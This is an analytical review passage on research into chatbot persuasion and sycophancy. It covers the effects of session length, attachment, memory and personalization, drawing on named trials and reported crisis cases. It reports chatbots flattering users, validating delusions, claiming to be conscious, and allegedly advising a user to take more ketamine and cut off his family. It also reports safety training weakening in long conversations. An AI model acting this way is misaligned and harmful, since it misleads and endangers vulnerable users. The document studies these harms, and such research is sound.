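### A flattering manner in spoken conversation

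A chatbot can flatter someone while disagreeing with them. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 British adults, some of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about 10 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that defended one of these positions, a chatbot with no assigned position, or a control group that recorded their own views. The researchers did not instruct any chatbot to persuade.

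Converted to a 100-point scale, the shifts in opinion were 9.6 points for the "not far enough" chatbot and 3.8 for the "too far" chatbot, each towards the chatbot's position. The chatbot without a position also moved opinion, by 3.7 points towards "not far enough". A chatbot that only agreed with everyone should not have shifted the average in one direction, so GPT-4o seems to have had a bias of its own.

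A language model classified 98 per cent of conversations with no assigned position as sycophantic, and 87 per cent of those with one. People in sycophantic conversations felt that the chatbot agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. But sycophancy had no detectable association with how much their opinions changed.

That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers didn't randomize sycophancy and only about one conversation in eleven lacked it. An overall comparison would also miss the effect of validation, because agreement should push people with opposite opinions in opposite directions. Frantzi and colleagues therefore checked whether the association depended on the participant's initial opinion. If anything, initial differences in opinion shrank slightly more in sycophantic conversations, though this could be chance.

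Their definition of sycophancy includes both agreeing outright and softening disagreement until it no longer challenges the user, so a chatbot could count as sycophantic while defending a position opposite to the user's. The experiment suggests that a flattering manner can make a conversation feel persuasive without changing anyone's mind. In the crisis cases, by contrast, the chatbot often agreed with the user's belief itself.

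### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Outside experiments, users seldom tell a chatbot to persuade them or to agree with them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what five models do without such instructions. They turned 40 Reddit posts into questions and had a language model play users who replied in 15 styles, from argumentative to emotional. Some of the 6,000 simulated conversations included an instruction to persuade, for comparison. Another model then searched the five models' replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

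In the audit, 7,654 of 7,657 replies from chatbots that had not been told to persuade contained at least one persuasion technique. So did 63.4 per cent of 372 comments that people had written under the original posts. The chatbot figure is less alarming than it sounds because the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9 per cent of replies. By this standard, a chatbot that gives a reason for its advice is persuading. No real users took part, so the audit can't show whether any of these techniques changed a belief.

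In conversations about politics or marketing, the models relied mainly on logic. When the topic was mental health, they offered encouragement in 53.1 per cent of replies, compared with 19.6 per cent overall, and compliments and affirmation also became more common. The same model may therefore argue in one conversation and validate the user in the next, depending on the topic, and experiments on policy would mostly capture the arguing.

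### Cases that fit neither description

Some crisis cases don't fit the idea that the user leads and the chatbot follows. If ChatGPT drew Mathias Habib into philosophical conversations unprompted, as his family's lawyers allege, it set at least part of the direction. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues, citing a New York Times report, write that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Unless he had proposed these steps himself, that advice went beyond validation.

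Beliefs about AI sentience, which came up in nine of Moore and colleagues' 19 logs, are another difficult case. A user may raise the question, but a chatbot that replies that it is conscious makes a new claim about itself that the user can't easily check.

The experiments that promoted conspiracy theories also blur the distinction between persuasion and validation, because the chatbots moved people towards theories they had named themselves but were unsure about. Someone who is 50 per cent sure of a theory partly believes it and partly doubts it, so a chatbot that argues for either side agrees with part of what the person already thinks. Being persuaded of a false belief may therefore feel much like being validated.

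The distinction applies better to individual messages than to whole cases. A chatbot might affirm a man's suspicion of his neighbour, add that the neighbour's new aerial is a listening device, and suggest that he confront him. The affirmation is validation, while the claim and the suggestion are attempts at persuasion. All three may affect him in the same way if he treats the chatbot as a source of independent evidence.

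This weakens the claim that persuasion and validation are separate psychological processes. The narrower claim about measurement holds up better. Researchers can't convert an average shift towards a conclusion they chose into the effect of a chatbot that adapts its conclusion to each user.

### Evidence that could separate them

An experiment could vary only who chooses the view the chatbot supports. Researchers would ask people for their opinion on a harmless question, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for a fixed answer, one that supports whatever opinion they gave, or no chatbot. If validation has an effect of its own, opinions in the supported group should move further apart than in the group with no chatbot, even if the average opinion stays the same. Conlon and Schwardmann came close to this design, but their chatbots supplied information along with agreement. Using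 a chatbot that agreed without adding facts would isolate the effect of agreement.

Another test is to warn people that the chatbot would have supported the opposite view just as readily. If people treat agreement as evidence, the warning should remove most of the agreement's effect, but it should do much less to weaken an argument made of facts that people can check. There is some reason to expect the warning to fail, since Chandra and colleagues note that both Torres and Allan Brooks kept spiralling after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. If warnings also failed in an experiment, the pull of validation would probably come from something other than faulty inference, such as the pleasure of feeling understood.

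To distinguish persuasion from validation in the crisis cases, researchers need to know who introduced each idea, which Mehta and colleagues' labels don't record. A case would fit validation if every new element of the belief came from the user, but persuasion would be the better description if the user began repeating details that only the chatbot had supplied. Neither pattern would prove that a different reply would have helped. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so even a chatbot that disagreed from the first message might have left the user just as convinced.

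## Does length of exposure explain the gap?

The simplest explanation for the gap is length of exposure. In a typical experiment, each participant talks with a chatbot for about ten minutes, while many people in the crisis cases had used one for a year. If every conversation shifts a person's opinion a little further, enough conversations could turn a ten-point shift into a fixed belief. Experiments and crisis cases would then show the same process at different stages. Few researchers have tested this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measure opinions immediately after the conversation and that longer follow-ups are rare.

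Length of exposure can mean the number of turns in a session, the hours per day, the number of sessions or the months of use. Someone can be a heavy user by one measure and a light user by another.

| Measure | Single-session experiments | Repeated trials | Crisis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in a session | Usually 3 to 8 | 7 to 20 (two trials) | Median 7, mean about 41, longest about 2,500 |
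| Time per day | 8 to 14 minutes, once | Minutes | About 14 hours in one extreme case |
| Number of sessions | 1 | 4 to about 28 | About 250 per user in the chat logs |
| Period of use | One day | 3 to 4 weeks | Median of 12 months in 64 reports |

The political experiments of 2025 couldn't have shown what a very long conversation does, because Hackenburg and colleagues capped each conversation at ten turns. The median conversation in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied was no longer than that, but session length could still matter, because more than 90 per cent of the messages came from the longer half of the conversations. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so that half can't have contained more than about 33,000 of the 391,562 messages.

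Individual cases suggest that months of use matter less than hours per day. Mathias Habib's family says he used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years before the three months that they believe harmed him. Allan Brooks's crisis took only three weeks, no longer than some trials, but he spent 300 hours using the chatbot in that time, or about 14 hours a day.

### If the effects added up

Suppose each session adds 10 points to someone's belief and 40 per cent of any effect survives a month, roughly as in the 2025 political experiments. Suppose also that the same proportion of what remains disappears each day. If a month has four weeks, about 79.5 per cent of an effect survives a week and 96.8 per cent survives a day.

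With one session a month, the belief first rises by 10 points. Four of those points remain when the next session adds 10 more, which makes 14. A month later 5.6 points remain, and the third session raises the total to 15.6. The total levels off when each session adds only as much as has faded since the last one. If r is the share that survives from one session to the next, the level just after a session is:

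level = 10 / (1 − r)

The effect levels off at 10 / 0.6, or about 17 points, with monthly sessions and near 49 points with weekly ones. With daily sessions it would level off near 311 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

At least one assumption must therefore be wrong, most likely the assumption that the effects add up. A person who hears the same argument for the tenth time has probably already taken in most of it, and someone already at 95 can rise by at most 5 points. Two other assumptions give very different results. In one, the person starts at 50 and each session closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, so the first session still adds 10 points. In the other, a repeated session only restores the part of the earlier effect that has faded.

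| Frequency | Effects add up | Each session closes a fifth of the distance | Repetition only restores the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 17 | 15 | 10 |
| Weekly | 49 | 27 | 10 |
| Daily | 311 (impossible) | 44 | 10 |

Steady decay is also doubtful. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, almost none would remain after ten months, but about 15 per cent of the AI's effect did in the 2026 contests with experts. Part of an effect may fade quickly and the rest slowly, and the slow part could then build up over a year of regular use. The kind of argument may also affect how long a change lasts. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, tracked people's attitudes to legal kidney markets and free trade for 18 weeks after a chat with GPT-3.5. Most changes lasted a week, but how long they lasted after that depended on the type of argument.

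Researchers would need an experiment to find out which column is right. Four weekly sessions should move people by 10, 18, 24 and then 29 points if effects add up, but the shift should stay at 10 if repetition only restores the effect.

### Four weekly conversations in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the spring of 2025, Italian adults talked with a chatbot once a week for four weeks, for ten turns each time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant kept the same model and topic throughout, with the topic being either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions and 770 passed the quality checks.

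In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), participants rated after every conversation how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The researchers sorted the ratings into five bands and followed people from week to week. Most people stayed in the same band or moved to a neighbouring one, and those who were strongly convinced at first rarely became much less so.

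The effects don't seem to have accumulated. If they had added up as in the first column of the table, conviction should have fallen by about 19 points between the first rating and the fourth. A fall of that size would have moved everyone who started in the top band (90 and above) out of it.

But participants also reported a fair amount of opinion change, often between 60 and 90 on the scale. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that people felt influenced temporarily but mostly kept their convictions. The wording of the conviction question leaves open the possibility that some changed their minds more lastingly. Participants wrote a new opening statement every week, so someone who changed their mind in the second week could have been fully convinced of a different "initial" argument in the third.

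The study is also a weak test of persuasion. The researchers had the chatbots point out fallacies in each participant's opening message rather than argue for a position. They also gave participants ready-made prompts for challenging the chatbot, such as asking whether it was sure. Participants gave their first rating only after the first conversation, so the study can't measure that conversation's effect. And because everyone talked with a chatbot, we can't know how much their opinions would have drifted without one.

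The title's claim that language models persuade "only" susceptible people goes too far. People who trusted language models more, and those who were more agreeable or extraverted, reported more opinion change. But the study did not randomize these traits, and people who trust a chatbot may be more willing to say it influenced them. The study gives some evidence that persuasion does not build up quickly over four short debates, but little evidence about a chatbot that keeps arguing for one conclusion or keeps agreeing with the user.

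### Three weeks of agreement

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested repeated agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a set of five studies with 3,075 participants. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks, and 84 per cent completed them all. The researchers wrote topics for which agreement could be bad advice, such as neglecting sleep or thinking of ending a friendship.

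People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). There was no clear difference between the groups in how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them or how intellectually humble they were.

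Most of these outcomes show little sign of building up over the three weeks. The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, so the first few conversations may have produced most of it. Participants felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. But that group did not become more certain of their views, and they were no more certain than people who used the neutral chatbot.

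That is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of agreement steadily raise an ordinary person's confidence. It is less informative about delusional spirals, because the researchers reset the chat history after each conversation and participants chose each topic from a list of 16. A belief from one conversation might never come up again, and the chatbot couldn't remind the participant of it. In a delusional spiral, the user usually returns to the same belief, often in the same conversation.

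The trial was also much less intense than the extreme cases. If each turn took as long as it did in the 2025 political experiments, the 12 conversations took two to five hours in total, compared with 300 hours for Brooks.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to different versions of a chatbot for four weeks, varying whether people typed or spoke to it and whether the conversations were personal. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day.

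In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the conditions they assigned, but they found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and conversation, while participants decided how much to talk beyond what the study required. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

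The randomized result doesn't show that a month of chatbot use is harmless either. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so if every version had increased loneliness by the same amount, comparing them would have shown no difference.

A published critique, *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, argues that participants who were more distressed at the start may simply have used the chatbot more. It gives the example of Jonny, who begins with the worst possible loneliness score of 32 and improves to 22 over the month. He may still be lonelier than most participants at the end, and if he used the chatbot heavily, a careless analyst would blame the chatbot for his loneliness.

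Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's initial scores, which deals with much of this problem, since Jonny's initial score of 32 already predicts a high final score. The adjustment can't account for a breakup in the second week that makes someone lonelier and leads them to talk with the chatbot every night. Analysing the change in each person's score, as the critique recommends, wouldn't solve this either, because the breakup would still cause both the heavier use and the change in loneliness.

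### Replies that change as a conversation grows

Long use might also be dangerous because the chatbot's behaviour changes. At the start of a conversation, a language model's input is little more than the developer's instructions and the user's question. After several hundred messages, most of the input may be the conversation itself, including the model's own earlier agreement with the user. The drift towards the participant's opinion that Jiang and colleagues observed may be a mild form of this change.

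OpenAI acknowledged a more serious problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The admission is credible because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation has to be for this to happen, or how often it does.

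OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In a later update on its mental health work, OpenAI described new tests that simulate extended conversations on the subject.

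OpenAI has also tested giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-related context, since a worrying pattern may be visible only across many messages. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. These are relative improvements, so we can't tell from them how many unsafe replies remained. All of these figures come from the company's own tests, and OpenAI still describes recognising risk that emerges over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

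If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, short single-session experiments will miss the problem no matter how many people take part. A study in which 70,000 people each exchange seven messages with a chatbot can't show what happens after 500 messages. The risk would also depend more on the length of each conversation than on how many months someone has used the chatbot. Someone who asks a few questions every day for a year, each in a new chat, would face less risk than someone who keeps one conversation going all weekend. Starting a new chat could offer less protection if the chatbot's memory brings in material from old ones.

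Developers can study this mechanism without putting anyone at risk, by having simulated users talk with a chatbot for hundreds of turns. Such tests could show when the replies become unsafe, but not how a real person would respond.

### Less sleep and fewer other voices

Long use can also do harm by taking time from other things. Someone who spends fourteen hours a day with a chatbot has ten left for sleep, meals, work and other people. Lost sleep can bring on mania in people prone to it, so very long sessions could contribute to a crisis even if no message was especially persuasive. None of the three trials tested this, because their participants usually talked for minutes at a time.

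Sleep loss and validation may also reinforce each other. OpenAI describes a hypothetical user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with curiosity could subtly strengthen the belief, and the excited user may then stay awake longer. In 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but someone who believes they are about to save the world can easily dismiss them.

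A chatbot may also displace the people who would have disagreed with the user. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 283 people with mental health problems who used chatbots as companions. The bad experiences they reported included social withdrawal and the reinforcement of false beliefs. The survey can't show how common these experiences are among other users, or whether the chatbot caused them.

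The three-week trial found no such withdrawal, but time spent with others may be the wrong measure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports a study in which 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough, and expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand. Both differences were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations).

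If that happened repeatedly, someone could have dinner with their family every evening and never mention the belief that occupied the rest of their day, so the family would have no chance to question it. It is unknown whether people keep such beliefs to themselves after talking with a chatbot, because the study measured what they expected of the next conversation, not whether it took place.

### Which comes first

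Long use and harm could also be correlated because people's existing problems lead them to use chatbots more. A manic person may sleep little and write a great deal, a frightened person may keep asking for reassurance, and a lonely person may have nobody else to talk to. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* argues that lonely people may turn to AI companions because they see them as safe and always available substitutes for human contact.

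A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether longer chatbot sessions lead to problems or result from them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* cites a survey of 404 people that linked longer sessions with problematic use and loneliness, which would fit either explanation. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of sentience are associated with longer conversations, but that finding doesn't show which came first either.

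Both explanations could be true of the same person. Someone may begin talking because they are anxious and continue because the chatbot agrees with them. The second step has some experimental support. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6 per cent said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. This was a stated choice after three short conversations, but it suggests that a chatbot's behaviour can affect how much people use it.

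The repeated trials rule out some strong claims. Compared with a neutral chatbot, three weeks of short conversations with a sycophantic one did not make the average adult withdraw from other people or grow steadily more certain. Because participants were randomly assigned, existing distress can't explain the changes the trial did find, such as the smaller preference for advice from friends and family. The Italian study also gives no sign that four weekly debates push most people towards the opposite view.

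These experiments can't rule out harm from using a chatbot 14 hours a day, exchanging several thousand messages in a single conversation, or using one for a year. They also can't rule out rare harm within a few weeks. The group using the sycophantic chatbot had roughly 340 people, and even if none had a breakdown, the true rate over three weeks could still have been almost 9 in 1,000. A month-long trial of chatbots that seek a relationship with the user has the same difficulty with rare outcomes.

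Length of exposure probably explains part of the gap, but the evidence points more to long sessions and many hours a day than to the number of months. Many people use chatbots for years for recipes and homework, while several of the best-documented crises developed within weeks. Nobody knows how much of the remaining association is due to people who were already unwell, because none of the trials randomized the amount of use. Researchers could recruit heavy chatbot users as volunteers, ask a random half to cut their daily time, and compare the two groups' sleep, social contact and beliefs.

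If dated chat logs in an individual case showed that the user's daily hours rose sharply before the first delusional message, long use would be a more plausible cause of the delusion. If the delusion came first, the long hours would look more like a consequence, though they could still have made it worse.

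## Do attachment and personalization explain the gap?

Over months of conversation, a user may become attached to a chatbot, looking forward to talking to it and feeling sad at the thought of losing it. If the product remembers earlier chats, it may also build up a lot of information about the user. A ten-minute experiment leaves out both. An attached user might accept claims they would question from a stranger, and a chatbot with a record of someone's fears might produce the arguments that person finds hardest to resist.

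Attachment or personalization can explain the gap only if it makes people easier to influence. Evidence that people in crisis cases were attached to their chatbots doesn't establish this, since a person can be very fond of a friend and still ignore that friend's advice.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people attached to it. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector at full strength (+1) made Llama-3.1-70B joke, express emotions, claim life experiences and show an interest in the relationship. Subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal, and at 0 the model behaved as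 usual. This let the researchers compare five levels of the same behaviour.

In the spring of 2025, a group of 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

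| Outcome (0 to 100 scales) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

The researchers assigned the chatbot versions at random, but the table compares warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so the difference between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one may be smaller than the table shows.

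Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something (finding it pleasant) and wanting it (feeling driven to continue). Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, which may partly explain it.

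The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. After the last task in the long study, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked with it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the short or long study. The warm versions also made people more interested in future AI companionship after a month of use. A single-session experiment would have missed this change, because one session had no detectable effect a month later.

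Wanting rose while liking fell for 23 per cent of participants. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of dependency and estimate that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them. Even a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking put someone in this category, so it is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

Conversations with the warm versions improved people's mood by 2.53 points on average, but this effect shrank over the month. Four weeks of use brought no detectable change in average emotional or social health, and the confidence intervals rule out a change of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than people who had used the chatbot once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than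 been harmed.

Moderate warmth (+0.5) produced the most attachment, and the highest level put people off. When the researchers rated 100 commercial and open models, the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, so many people were already using fairly warm chatbots.

The warm versions also changed what people believed about AI. After a month, participants who had used them rated AI 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious. The increase in ratings of actual consciousness didn't appear after a single session. Nobody had told the chatbot to argue that AI is conscious, but its descriptions of its feelings and experiences indirectly suggested it. This is the trial's closest result to the crisis cases, because all 19 users in Moore and colleagues' logs treated their chatbots as sentient.

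### Companion apps and borrowed relationships

Replika is an app people use for friendship and romance. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, though, a comparison of final scores would often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

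People who wanted more social connection at the start of the trial saw Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the chatbot influences the rest of a person's life because the person sees a mind in it. The trial did not randomize how humanlike people found Replika, so this part of the evidence is correlational. Their main measure of impact also ignored direction, so someone who found Replika very helpful could score as high as someone who found it very harmful.

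Much of a user's relationship with a chatbot may come from what the user brings to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions and had 110 of them talk with a plain, unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first participants saw the new chatbot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. How they saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw the new one. The study had no comparison group, so some of the convergence may come from getting used to the new chatbot.

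### Attachment without a measure of influence

None of these three papers reports whether people who are attached to a chatbot are easier to persuade. Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness, social health and perceptions of the chatbot, while Hwang and colleagues measured engagement, disclosure and the strength of the relationship.

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could show whether a warm chatbot changes more minds than a cold one, and whether its advantage is larger in the fourth week than in the first. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Every week the chatbot also talked with them about a moral dilemma and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left these results for a separate manuscript.

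Until then, the evidence is indirect and doesn't clearly support attachment as the explanation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and personality of chatbots discussing charitable giving. This changed trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations. In the spoken conversations about feminism, people enjoyed sycophantic exchanges more, but their opinions didn't change more. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, people who trusted AI moved further, although the researchers hadn't randomized trust. None of these experiments tested an attachment that had grown over weeks.

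The steering vector in the relationship-seeking trial also made the model more sycophantic. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants received. Even if the trial clearly showed that the warm versions were more influential, the cause might be that they agreed more, whether or not anyone felt attached to them.

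### GPT-4 in a debate

Personalization has a longer record of direct tests. The best known is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in 600 online debates. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned the sides at random. Opponents had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

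In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. They compared each condition with debates between two people who had no such information.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
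|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81.2 per cent increase turns even odds into odds of 1.81 to 1, or a probability of 64.4 per cent. This is the source of the widely quoted finding that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it combines the effect of the model with the effect of the data.

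Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the effect of personalization. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent (P = 0.07), which includes both no benefit and a more than doubling of the odds. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage from personalization.

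The researchers also measured features of the writing such as tone, length and analytical language, and GPT-4's debates looked much the same with personal data as without it. This gives some reason for doubt, though the arguments could still have differed in content, for instance by stressing jobs to someone who was unemployed.

### Larger tests of personalization

The 2025 political experiments had enough participants to detect a much smaller benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. In the first, they put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, they used the same information to select the reply that a second model predicted would persuade that person most.

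Together these methods added 0.43 percentage points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. Personalization probably helped, but by less than a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. This estimate is more precise than the debate experiment's and consistent with it, because the debate experiment's corrected interval includes a very small benefit.

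Written messages show a similar pattern. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes were no more effective on average than a good generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both, so a chatbot that guesses wrongly about someone may lose influence.

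Psychological data may be more useful than demographic data for personalizing messages. Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's personality or political outlook did better than unmatched ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites the view that personalization needs psychological data to work, but describes the overall findings as conflicting.

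Some researchers also count Costello and colleagues' 2024 conspiracy study as a success for personalization (e.g. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026). GPT-4 Turbo responded to each believer's own evidence, which is surely more relevant to a conspiracy belief than the person's age. But the study had no group that received an untailored rebuttal, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the tailoring.

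### Six facts and a year of disclosures

A simple calculation shows why demographic facts might add so little. Suppose half of listeners care most about a policy's cost and half about its fairness, and that an argument moves them 12 points if it fits their concern and 6 if it doesn't. A chatbot that picks arguments at random would move people 9 points on average.

| What the chatbot has to go on | How often it picks the right argument | Average effect | Gain |
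|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 9.0 | – |
| Age and political party | 55% | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Months of conversations | 95% | 11.7 | 2.7 |

Demographic facts are weak clues to what a particular person cares about, so the gain from them is small. The gain from months of conversations, which are a much better clue, is nine times as large. Yet even perfect knowledge of what the person cares about would add only 3 points here. A chatbot could also get much of the benefit without any data, by using both arguments or asking the listener what matters to them. The comparison group in a chat experiment always gets some personalization, because people reveal things about themselves as they talk.

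The political experiments are some evidence that better data wouldn't make chatbots much more persuasive. The chatbots had each person's own reasons for their opinion, which are more informative than age or party, and still gained less than a point from them. But a paragraph about railway policy reveals little that could be used against its writer. A user who has spent a year telling a chatbot about a divorce, a fear of illness and a distrust of doctors has revealed the kind of weaknesses that manipulation often exploits. Chatbots in a policy experiment have little opportunity to exploit them.

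Memory also differs from a demographic profile because it can contain what the chatbot said earlier. If a summary records that the user is developing a new theory of physics, the chatbot may assume in the next conversation that the theory is sound. A false belief can then carry over from one chat to the next, even if the chatbot's arguments are no better tailored to the user. Dohnány and colleagues' feedback-loop account predicts this kind of harm, and an experiment that gives the chatbot a stranger's age and political party can't detect it.

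### Tests of conversation memory

Kirk and colleagues randomized whether the chatbot had memory in their month-long trial. For the version with memory, GPT-4o summarized each conversation, including facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given, and what it had said about itself. The chatbot received these summaries in later sessions. Participants noticed the difference, rating this version's memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without memory.

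Memory nevertheless had no detectable effect on most outcomes, including how likeable or engaging people found the chatbot and their emotional and social health. It did shift their view of the chatbot slightly from tool towards friend (3.0 points), and it made AI in general seem more conscious to them (4.5 points). People whose chatbot had no memory rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalized than the cold ones, so some of the feeling of being known may come from a friendly manner.

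In *Tailored to you*, a study of chatbot advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, or no personal information. The questionnaire covered personality, life events and habits, so the profile was much more detailed than six demographic facts.

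People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but personalization didn't speed this up. To test over-reliance, the researchers had the chatbot suggest unusual uses for a household object and told participants that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Neither kind of personalization made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it shows more willingness to take reasonable suggestions, which isn't manipulation.

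After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than those with the ordinary one. Memory can't explain this in the memory group, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Both personalized versions had the same instructions on how to tailor replies, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. An experiment on memory can easily measure the effect of such instructions by mistake.

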